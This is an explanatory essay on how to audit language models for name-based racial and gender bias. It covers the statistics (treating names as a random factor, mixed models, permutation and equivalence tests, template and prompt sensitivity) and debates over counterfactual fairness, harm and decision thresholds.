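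Herbert Clark described this mistake in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) retells his example, in which two researchers test the same hypothesis with 20 words each, treat those words as if there were no others, and get significant but contradictory results. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) describes a similar problem in experiments on implicit attitudes. These experiments show participants photographs of particular African American and White people, but researchers seldom account for the choice of photographs in their analysis. In a name test, the sentences correspond to the participants and the names to the photographs.

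### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an auditor tests 20 Black-associated and 20 White-associated names in 144 sentence frames. The system scores anger 0.008 higher, on average, with the Black-associated names. The difference between the two group averages has a standard deviation of 0.01 across frames. Within each group, the names' average scores over all the frames have a standard deviation of 0.02.

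If only the sentences count as a sample, the standard error and the $t$ value are:

$$SE = \frac{0.01}{\sqrt{144}} \approx 0.0008, \qquad t = \frac{0.008}{0.0008} \approx 9.6$$

(The $t$ value uses the unrounded standard error.) If the names count as a sample instead, they are:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.02^2}{20} + \frac{0.02^2}{20}} \approx 0.0063, \qquad t = \frac{0.008}{0.0063} \approx 1.3$$

With the larger standard error, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.005 to 0.021, so the average could easily have the opposite sign for another 40 names.

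The smaller standard error would also produce many false positives. If the two groups of names had the same average in the long run, two lists of 20 would still differ by chance, typically by about 0.006. The 2018 audit's strict threshold corresponds to a difference of 0.0033 here. About 60 percent of pairs of lists would exceed it, and an auditor would report a significant racial difference that doesn't exist. In simulated experiments, Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, also found that tests that allowed for only one source of variation gave, in extreme cases, false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

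More sentences would not help, because the standard error from the names would still be 0.0063 with 10,000 frames. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* reports the equivalent result for psychology, where a study's sample of stimuli usually caps its chance of detecting an effect, however many participants it recruits. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.008, the auditor in the example would need about 100 names per group.

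Whether the average holds for other names depends on how much the scores vary from name to name. With a standard deviation of 0.005 instead of 0.02, $t$ would be about 5. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not publish this standard deviation for the 219 systems, so their results could hold for names in general or depend on a few unusual names. Agreement among the systems doesn't show which is true, and the same applies to Törnberg's 19 models.

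If a question concerns only the names tested, the standard error can be based on the number of sentences alone. Generalizing to other names requires the larger standard error, which assumes that the tested names resemble a random draw from a wider pool, and they rarely do. Törnberg, for example, kept only the most distinctive names in each group, so even a correct interval would describe distinctive names, not typical ones.

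### Same-group swaps as a baseline

The simplest check is a same-group swap: replace Adam with Ryan, or Darnell with Jamel, and record how far the score moves.

This baseline matters most for unsigned effects, which ignore the direction of a difference. If scores in the invented example follow a bell curve, two names from the same group differ by an average of 0.0226, and two names from different groups differ by an average of 0.0235. The increase over the baseline is 0.0009, so a report that gave only the 0.0235 would make the effect of race look 26 times as large as that increase.

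*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), an audit of search software, includes such comparisons. Its 120 pairs of names include some from different groups, some from the same group and some matched on frequency. It also tests other edits, replacing "dedicated" with "committed", Harvard with Stanford, or Emily with an invented string such as "Zephyrox". These edits measure how sensitive the software is to any change of wording, but they are not neutral controls. The paper notes that institutions can carry social associations and that an invented string may not register as a name.

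### Shuffling the group labels

For a signed effect, an auditor can adapt the shuffling test from the résumé audit. The auditor averages each name's scores over all the sentences, then randomly reassigns the group labels among the 40 names, keeping men's and women's names balanced. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap between the groups at least as large as the real one, in either direction. In the example it would be about 0.2, meaning that about one shuffle in five would produce a gap at least as large as the racial one.

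A test for an effect of race has to keep each name's race label the same throughout a shuffle. Nghiem and colleagues instead shuffled labels separately within each set of résumé summaries, so the same name could count as Black in one set and White in another. That is a valid test of whether names had any influence on the summaries. But if one unusual name raised its group's average, the difference between groups could be significant even though race played no part.

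### Models with random effects

A mixed-effects model handles both samples at once. For name $i$ in sentence frame $j$, the score is:

$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G_i + u_i + v_j + w_j G_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$G_i$ is 1 for a Black-associated name and 0 for a White-associated one, so $\beta_1$ is the name effect. The other terms describe variation around it. Some names score higher than others in their group ($u_i$), some frames score higher whatever the name ($v_j$), and the gap between the groups is wider in some frames than in others ($w_j$). The remainder, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, is specific to one name in one frame. The model treats $u_i$, $v_j$ and $w_j$ as random effects, meaning random draws from a population, and estimates how widely each varies. The standard error of $\beta_1$ then reflects all of them.

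*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) explains which terms a model needs for a given design. Each name belongs to one group, so it needs only its own baseline, $u_i$. Each frame appears with both groups, so it needs its own group effect, $w_j$, as well as a baseline. In the paper's simulations, models that left out terms like $w_j$ could have very high false-positive rates.

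The 2018 frames also come from only eleven templates. Frames that differ only in the emotion word are not independent samples of English, so the statistical model should include random effects for templates as well as frames.

Published audits don't always include these terms. Bhetwal and colleagues studied which names a language model chooses, and the statistical model they describe has a term for each sentence but none for each name. If the language model often chooses one popular name from the 1980s for reasons specific to that name, this can show up in the analysis as an effect of age or popularity.

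A single estimate of $\beta_1$ can also hide how much the effect varies between stimuli. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) criticizes mixed models for assuming that effects spread symmetrically around their mean, and recommends plotting the effect of every stimulus. In one of his examples, participants chose partners from photographs that showed them in an expansive or a constricted pose. On average, the pose made almost no difference for Black partners, whom participants chose 23 percent of the time in one pose and 22 percent in the other. But they chose one man 47 percent of the time in the constricted pose and 13 percent in the expansive one, and the pose had a significant effect for about half of the photographs.

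Simonsohn and two coauthors argue that five to ten carefully chosen stimuli are often enough, because the priority is to make sure that an effect has the supposed cause. That advice suits a test of whether a model responds to race or to something else that names signal. It is less suited to claims about Black-associated names in general, since ten names give an imprecise average however carefully an auditor picks them. The plot is useful in both cases and easy to make, because a language model can score every name in every sentence.

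### Many tests, and claims of no effect

Benito-Santos and colleagues calculate that even six independent tests at the usual threshold have a 27 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. Most audits therefore need a correction for multiple tests, like the one in the 2018 audit. But this correction can't fix a standard error that leaves out the variation between names. The $t$ of 9.6 in the example would remain significant even after a correction for millions of tests.

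The opposite mistake is to report "no effect" because a result was not significant. In the example, $t$ is 1.3 when the names count as a sample, but the data are compatible with an effect of 0.02 as well as with none. An equivalence test is the appropriate way to support a claim of no effect:

1. Before seeing the results, choose the largest effect that would be too small to matter, for instance 0.01 in either direction.
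2. Compute a 90 percent confidence interval that allows for the choice of names and sentences.
3. Conclude that the effect is negligible only if the whole interval lies between −0.01 and 0.01.

The 90 percent level is correct because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at 5 percent, one against each limit. The interval in the example runs from about −0.003 to 0.019, so the audit shows neither an effect nor the absence of one. If the true effect were zero, the auditor would need about 70 names per group for an 80 percent chance of passing both tests.

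Two of the 2026 audits come close to this standard. Nghiem and colleagues called sentiment differences below 0.01 negligible even when they were statistically significant, but judged the observed difference rather than an interval around it. Vohra and Ravikiran's interval for the effect of Black names on shortlisting would pass an equivalence test with a limit of one percentage point, if the interval accounts for the choice of names.

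### Rewording the templates

The choice of sentences can matter as much as the choice of names. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took the seven emotional templates from the 2018 audit and wrote 40 variants with similar meanings. For example, "The conversation with [person] was irritating" became "My exchange with [person] was irritating". The researchers kept the variants that a majority of a small group of language-processing experts approved.

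The researchers trained one model, RoBERTa, on the valence tweets from the 2018 competition and tested it for gender bias, not racial bias. For each template, they used a paired t-test to compare the probability of positive sentiment between sentences about men and sentences about women.

| Original template | Result with the original | Variants with the same result | Variants with a different result |
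|---|---|---|---|
| [person] feels … | Men higher | 3 | 2 |
| [person] found himself/herself in … | Men higher | 3 | 4 |
| [person] made me feel … | Men higher | 4 | 1 |
| [person] told us all about … | Men higher | 6 | 0 |
| The conversation with [person] was … | Men higher | 3 | 3 |
| The situation makes [person] feel … | Men higher | 6 | 0 |
| I made [person] feel … | Not significant | 2 | 3 |

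The conclusion changed for 13 of the 40 variants. A significant difference disappeared in nine, a new one appeared in three, and the direction reversed in one. These counts may overstate how much the average over many templates varied, because a difference can lose its significance by shrinking slightly and the paper gives only these categories for sentiment. An audit with a single template would still have had a fair chance of reaching a different conclusion if the template had been worded differently.

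Other tasks showed larger changes. In a fill-in-the-blank test with the template "[target] is [attribute]", the model linked 22 percent of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised the share to 67 percent, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6 percent. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), which tested more models and more extensive changes to the test sentences, reached conclusions consistent with these results.

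### Instructions and repeated runs

A general language model also needs an instruction, and the choice of instruction can affect the result. Young and Matthews review several audits of such models. In one, models writing hiring emails favored White over Hispanic applicants, but the pattern depended on the prompt. In another, Black women received the least advantageous advice across 42 prompt templates, so some results hold when the prompt is reworded. In the audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, the choice between rating applicants and ranking them had effects as large as the demographic ones.

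The result depends on the sentence as well as the instruction. When Bhetwal and colleagues had models pick a name for "_ recently got in a fight with a spouse", the models favored female-sounding names more strongly than they did for the average sentence. An audit of gender and anger that used several such sentences would report a larger effect than one that used sentences about school or work.

Sampling also adds noise. *Instability Floors* (2026) measures how often medical AI agents change their decision when they receive the same case again. The rate was 8.7 percent for the main model and ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent across six models. Changing 10 percent of decisions after a name swap could be a strong sign of name sensitivity in one model and less than the usual noise in another. Setting the temperature to 0 removed the noise in three of the four models that the researchers ran themselves,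 but decisions still differed in 2.7 percent of comparisons for the fourth and 2.3 percent for a model on a provider's servers. Auditors therefore have to measure the noise for each model and setting, even at temperature 0.

### Other languages and models

A pattern that holds across English templates may not hold in another language. For *Bias Beyond English* (2023), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues worked with native speakers to translate the 2018 templates into Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. They trained a simple word-based classifier and a pre-trained BERT model on Amazon reviews in each of these languages and in English.

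The English models tended to be less biased than those in the other languages, and the word-based classifiers were the most biased in every language. In the 2018 audit, by contrast, the pattern most submissions shared probably came from resources that the word-count baseline lacked. A rule such as "pre-training adds bias" therefore doesn't hold across tasks.

The models also made different types of error, so two with the same average could fail in quite different ways. The German word-based classifier sometimes changed its label from very positive to very negative when the sentence mentioned a minority group. The pre-trained German model more often changed neutral labels to negative, but it also made more changes in the opposite direction, which partly offset the negative ones. In Japanese, the word-based classifier often changed neutral labels to very negative, while the pre-trained model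 made many smaller changes.

The tests being compared differ in method as well as language. Only the English and Spanish race tests used names, and the Chinese test covered only gender. The German test compared a phrase such as "the Turk" with a plain "him", so only one sentence in each pair had a group label. This difference in method may partly explain why racial bias was higher in German than in English. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend that later studies test several paraphrases of each template.

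### What a study should report

For readers to interpret an average name effect, a study should give at least:

1. The exact model version, its settings, the full instruction and the dates of the runs.
2. Every name and every sentence, with an explanation of how the researchers chose them and what larger set they are meant to represent.
3. The scale, the direction of subtraction, and whether the effect is signed or unsigned.
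4. A confidence interval that allows for the choice of both names and sentences, or a plain statement that the result applies only to the names tested.
5. The average score for each name and the effect for each template.
6. The size of same-group swaps and, for sampled answers, of differences between repeated runs.
7. The result with several wordings of the templates and the instruction.
8. The number of tests, the correction, and which comparisons the researchers planned in advance.
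9. For a claim of no effect, the limit that counts as negligible and the reason for choosing it.

Most of these checks require no extra requests to the model. An audit that scores every name in every sentence can reuse those scores for the same-group swaps, the shuffles, the random effects and the plot of individual names.

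## When a difference between paired sentences counts as bias

An audit that passes all of these checks shows only that a model assigns, say, 0.01 more anger to a sentence when it names Darnell instead of Adam. Calling this difference bias means that the scores should have been equal, or at least that the difference is wrong in some way. Researchers disagree about what would make it wrong, and their reasons can lead to different verdicts on the same pair of sentences.

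### The same score for the same text

Most name tests assume invariance, the principle that a model's output should not change when only the group changes. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues apply it by treating any systematic difference in sentiment between paired sentences as bias. The principle is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to know the right score. An auditor who doesn't know how much anger "Darnell feels angry" expresses can still argue that it expresses as much as "Adam feels angry".

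*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) finds the same causal idea of discrimination in résumé audits, mathematical definitions of fairness and US law. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) quotes an employment court decision that is often cited for this idea. The question in that decision is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same".

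Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this idea into a formal definition. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person and every alternative group $a'$:

$$\Pr[\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a] = \Pr[\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a]$$

Here $a$ is the person's actual group on a protected attribute, such as race, $x$ is everything else recorded about them, and the subscript on the prediction $\hat{Y}$ is the group the calculation assumes. The left side is the probability of prediction $y$ for the person as they are, and the right side is the probability of the same prediction if they had belonged to group $a'$.

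Testing for counterfactual fairness requires more than swapping a name, because anything influenced by the attribute being tested, such as race, has to change too. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do drivers of a certain race, who are no more likely than anyone else to be aggressive or have accidents. The insurer never uses race, but changing a driver's race would change the likely color of the car and therefore the price, so the price is unfair. In a simple linear model, the insurer could fix this by adding race to the calculation, which separates the two reasons for buying a red car.

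The definition works only if we know what race influences. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* quotes an example by the philosopher Lily Hu about Jamal, a Black high school student with a grade average of 3.7. To find out whether an employer treated him fairly, we have to compare him with a White counterpart, Greg. The verdict could depend on whether we give Greg the same 3.7, a 3.9 to reflect the racial gap in grades at their school, or a 3.82 at a mostly White school nearby.

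Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, avoid this difficulty by changing words in a text and not the identity of a person. They start from a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a probability of 2 percent. Their definition of fairness is:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$$

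for every text $x$ and every version $x'$ that swaps one identity term for another, where $f$ is the model's score and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Because the rule applies to each pair separately, it can disagree with the name effect. With a tolerance of 0.02, a model that adds 0.01 to every sentence about Darnell passes. A model that adds 0.1 to half of those sentences and subtracts 0.1 from the other half fails, although its name effect is zero. The definition does not say how large $\epsilon$ should be, so someone still has to decide which differences matter.

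Garg and colleagues also describe pairs that should not get the same score. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" is not, so a toxicity classifier that rated them equally would be wrong. Requiring equal scores in such cases could harm the more vulnerable group. To limit the problem, they concentrated on comments that human raters had labeled nontoxic, where they expected fewer such pairs. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also note that requiring equal scores makes no sense for detecting hate speech. Finding these exceptions takes knowledge of how people use the words.

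### Whether a person's race can be swapped

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that imagining an experiment in which only race changes is the wrong way to understand discrimination. In a 1984 television sketch that looks like a perfect experiment of this kind, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on makeup to pass as a White man, and a shop worker lets him have a newspaper for free.

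In her view, "the same person with another race" has no clear meaning. Race is a social category that slavery, segregation and immigration law created, and it still affects a person's medical care, neighborhood and schooling. An experimenter who removes all of these differences between two people leaves only the signs of race, such as skin color or a name, while one who keeps the differences is no longer comparing identical people.

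Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a similar argument against causal models, which assume that a researcher can change one factor without altering how the others work. Their example is an attempt to measure the effect of being Catholic while holding constant attendance at Sunday Mass and belief in the Pope's infallibility. Attending Mass and holding that belief are part of what "Catholic" means, rather than effects of being Catholic. One Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics attended Saturday synagogue services instead, the category itself would be different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that race and sex work the same way.

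One reply is to change the race that the decision-maker perceives, which doesn't require changing anyone's race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, apply this approach to death penalty cases by asking how a prosecutor would act after perceiving a defendant as White instead of Black. Greiner explains in *Timing Is Everything* that the treatment naturally begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait.

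Whether a researcher may hold a factor constant depends on when it occurs. Kohler-Hausmann describes a lawsuit in which an expert analyzed 20,059 traffic stops, and the judge objected that the analysis left out how drivers had behaved toward the police. But officers observe this behavior only after they have perceived a driver's ethnicity, and that perception may affect both how the encounter goes and what they write down. Someone auditing a chatbot would face the same problem in a long conversation, because a user's later messages respond to the model's earlier replies. A template sentence avoids this problem because its wording is fixed in advance.

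In another reply, *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) propose dividing race into elements and studying one at a time. A researcher can measure the effect of exposure to a racial cue, or vary one element among people of the same group. In a later lecture, Wasow and Sen (2025) recommend choosing an element that is relevant to the question and can be changed. Names meet both conditions, and some are closely tied to race. About 90 percent of Americans with the surname Washington are Black, and 98 percent of those called Yoder are White.

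Under both replies, a name test is meaningful but supports a narrower conclusion. Kohler-Hausmann points out that Greiner and Rubin's approach assumes it makes no difference how the decision-maker comes to perceive race. This assumption fails for language models, since names, stated labels and dialect have had different effects on the same model. There is therefore no single "effect of perceived race" on a model, and a name test measures the effect of one element, the name.

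Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) further object, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, that perceiving race changes how people see everything else. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where an anthropologist shows people a woman moving her lips and waving a small stick. If she has a pointy hat and warts, people see a witch casting a spell. Otherwise they see a woman talking to herself. The hat and warts change what people see her doing as well as what kind of person they see. The paper also cites a 1996 finding that people more readily described a push as violent when they thought the person pushing was Black.

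This is a serious problem for a study that tries to separate a prosecutor's response to race from the response to a defendant's conduct. It is less serious for emotion attribution, because the interpretation of the conduct is the outcome being measured. The test is supposed to detect whether a model attributes more anger to Darnell than to Adam for the same push.

Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audits can provide evidence of discrimination, but only together with an account of what the categories mean and how people ought to be treated. An employer who dislikes freckles is irrational, but is not taking part in a long history of exclusion. Similarly, a model that assigns Adam 0.01 more anger than Ryan has a quirk, but a gap of the same size between Lakisha and Katie is more serious because it fits a stereotype that has harmed people. The formula for the name effect does not take that stereotype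 into account.

### Who is harmed, and how

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that many never explained why the behavior they measured was harmful. They cite the score differences in the 2018 audit as an example of results that researchers have treated as self-evident racial bias, but credit the audit with drawing on a well-studied stereotype, the "Angry Black Woman". They want researchers to state which behavior is harmful, to whom, in what way and why.

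"Language (Technology) is Power", a survey of 146 papers on bias in language processing, distinguishes two kinds of harm. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes something unfairly, such as jobs or credit. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, portrays it less favorably than others or ignores its existence. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on stereotypes often mentioned hiring without testing any hiring decision.

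A higher anger score could cause either kind of harm. If a company blocks messages that score high for anger, people with certain names lose access to its service. If it uses the scores to report that its Black customers are angrier than others, it spreads a stereotype, even if nobody loses anything tangible. Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harm matters in its own right. But a score that nobody sees and no system uses causes neither harm, however consistent the difference is.

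Their discussion of toxicity filters gives an example of a full explanation. If a filter rates tweets in African American English as more offensive, people may think worse of the dialect, platforms may remove more of its speakers' tweets, and the speakers may have to change how they write. A researcher could investigate each of these claims separately.

The main difficulty with this standard is that the developer of a general language model can't foresee every use. If a difference counted as bias only after someone had identified a victim, a fault could spread through many products first. A measured name effect is a useful warning before then.

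### When a name is evidence

Requiring invariance means treating a name as irrelevant, but names carry information about traits such as class and age, and a good guess uses all the available information. Suppose two groups are equally large, and in some situation 60 percent of one and 40 percent of the other feel angry. A model that ignores names can do no better than 50 percent when it guesses whether a person is angry. A model that uses names would be right 60 percent of the time if names identified the group perfectly, and 56 percent of the time if they identified it correctly in 80 percent of cases. From this point of view, requiring equal scores makes the model less accurate.

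This argument needs evidence that the groups really differ, and a model's own associations don't provide it. For instance, the 2018 word-count baseline learned its associations from a few thousand tweets, and which names happened to appear in those tweets is very weak evidence of how angry people with those names are.

The data used to check accuracy can also be biased. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Neighborhoods with more police have more arrests, so the model learns where the police have been. Similarly, if annotators tend to see anger in Black people's messages, a model that learns the same tendency will look more accurate when researchers test it against the annotators' emotion labels.

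Even accurate information may be unfair to use. Kusner and colleagues describe a world in which prejudiced employers turn away qualified applicants of one race, who then default on loans more often. Race therefore predicts default, but their definition of fairness still rules out using that prediction in lending decisions, because doing so would punish people again for something outside their control. Requiring invariance here is a moral choice that accepts some loss of accuracy.

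### Three texts

The table applies these positions to three sentences to show where they agree. Each cell shows whether a position counts it as bias when a model assigns more anger to the sentence with the name Lakisha than to the same sentence with Katie.

| Position | "___ feels angry." | "I saw ___ in the market." | "___ fell silent when the jury acquitted the officer." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict invariance | Bias | Bias | Bias |
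| Invariance with exceptions | Bias | Bias | Possibly justified |
| Names as evidence | Bias, unless names predict how angry an "angry" person is | Bias, if the question is what the text expresses | Justified, if the information is accurate |
| Harm | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | Depends on the use |

The opening sentence states the emotion, so a name can't help a model choose between anger and sadness. But the sentence doesn't specify the intensity, and an angry person may be mildly annoyed or furious. Defending a higher intensity score for Lakisha would require evidence that, among people described as angry, those named Lakisha are angrier than those with the other name.

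The sentence about the market expresses no emotion, so a model that labels it should give that answer for both names. The right answer is less obvious if the model is asked how likely the person is to be angry. It can then use only the name and how often people are angry in general, and any difference between its answers for Lakisha and Katie amounts to judging an individual by her group. Törnberg's questions about strangers are close to this case. An auditor should therefore specify whether the model is to label the emotion in the text or guess what the person feels.

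The courtroom sentence is ambiguous, since silence could mean anger, grief, relief or shock. Suppose the officer had shot a Black teenager, and surveys had found more anger about such verdicts among Black Americans than among White Americans. Many readers would then think Lakisha was somewhat more likely to be angry, and would not call that guess prejudiced. Whether a system should act on the guess is a separate question. It might help a counseling service offer support, but it could expose Lakisha to unwarranted suspicion if the police used it to look for potential troublemakers.

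An auditor could ask people to label each version without seeing the other, and set aside pairs that get different labels. Garg and colleagues relied on human ratings in a similar way. But if the raters share a stereotype, the auditor will set aside the pairs that would show the model has learned it. It is safer to report ambiguous texts separately and to base a claim of bias on texts that state the emotion or contain none. The 2018 corpus largely meets this standard, since almost all of its sentences state an emotion.

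### How many messages a shift of 0.01 affects

The practical importance of a small shift depends on how the scores are used. Suppose a company scores a million messages with Black-associated names and flags every message above 0.8. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 without a name effect, it flags 200,000. If the names raise every score by 0.01, the 1 percent of messages that would have scored between 0.79 and 0.80 also exceed the threshold, so the company flags 10,000 more.

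With evenly spread scores, the number of additional flags is the same at other thresholds, but the relative increase is not:

| Threshold | Flagged without the shift | Flagged with the shift | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 500,000 | 510,000 | 2% |
| 0.80 | 200,000 | 210,000 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100% |

A company that flags only the most extreme messages would flag twice as many of them because of the names.

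Real scores are rarely spread so evenly. For a small shift $\delta$, the general formula is:

$$\text{additional flags} \approx N \times g(c) \times \delta$$

where $N$ is the number of messages and $g(c)$ is the density of scores near the threshold $c$, which is 1 when the scores are evenly spread. If few messages score near the threshold and the density is 0.1, the same shift adds about 1,000 flags. If many do and the density is 5, it adds about 50,000. Nobody can tell from the number 0.01 alone whether a name effect is negligible.

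### What a zero average leaves open

An average difference of zero doesn't show that a system is fair, because differences in opposite directions can cancel. Some researchers use unsigned effects for this reason. Suppose the names in the example raise scores by 0.01 when a message would otherwise score above 0.5, and lower them by 0.01 when it would otherwise score below 0.5. The average effect is zero, but every message near the threshold of 0.8 gets a higher score, so the company still flags 10,000 more messages. An auditor who knows the threshold should measure the effect on the decision as well as on the score.

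A model can also treat names identically and still work better for one group. Suppose a classifier detects 90 percent of angry messages about billing and 60 percent of those about deliveries, whatever name they contain. Swapping names would show no effect. But if 80 percent of one group's angry messages are about billing and the rest are about deliveries, the classifier detects 84 percent of them. For a group with those proportions reversed, it detects 66 percent.

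Comparing error rates reveals this problem but can miss others. Equality of odds, a common standard, requires a classifier to be right equally often for each group, both when the emotion is present and when it is absent. Garg and colleagues explain that a model can meet this standard but fail a swap test, or the reverse. If two groups appear in different kinds of text, a model might label all the real texts correctly and still make mistakes whenever an auditor puts one group's terms into the other's texts.

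Finally, a name test measures only the effect of names. A company could reduce that effect to zero by replacing every name with the same placeholder before passing the message to the model. Garg and colleagues tested this method, which they call blindness, on identity terms. They warn that a model may still discriminate through other signals associated with a group, as the insurer did through the color of a car. Dialect, for example, would remain in the messages after the company removed the names.
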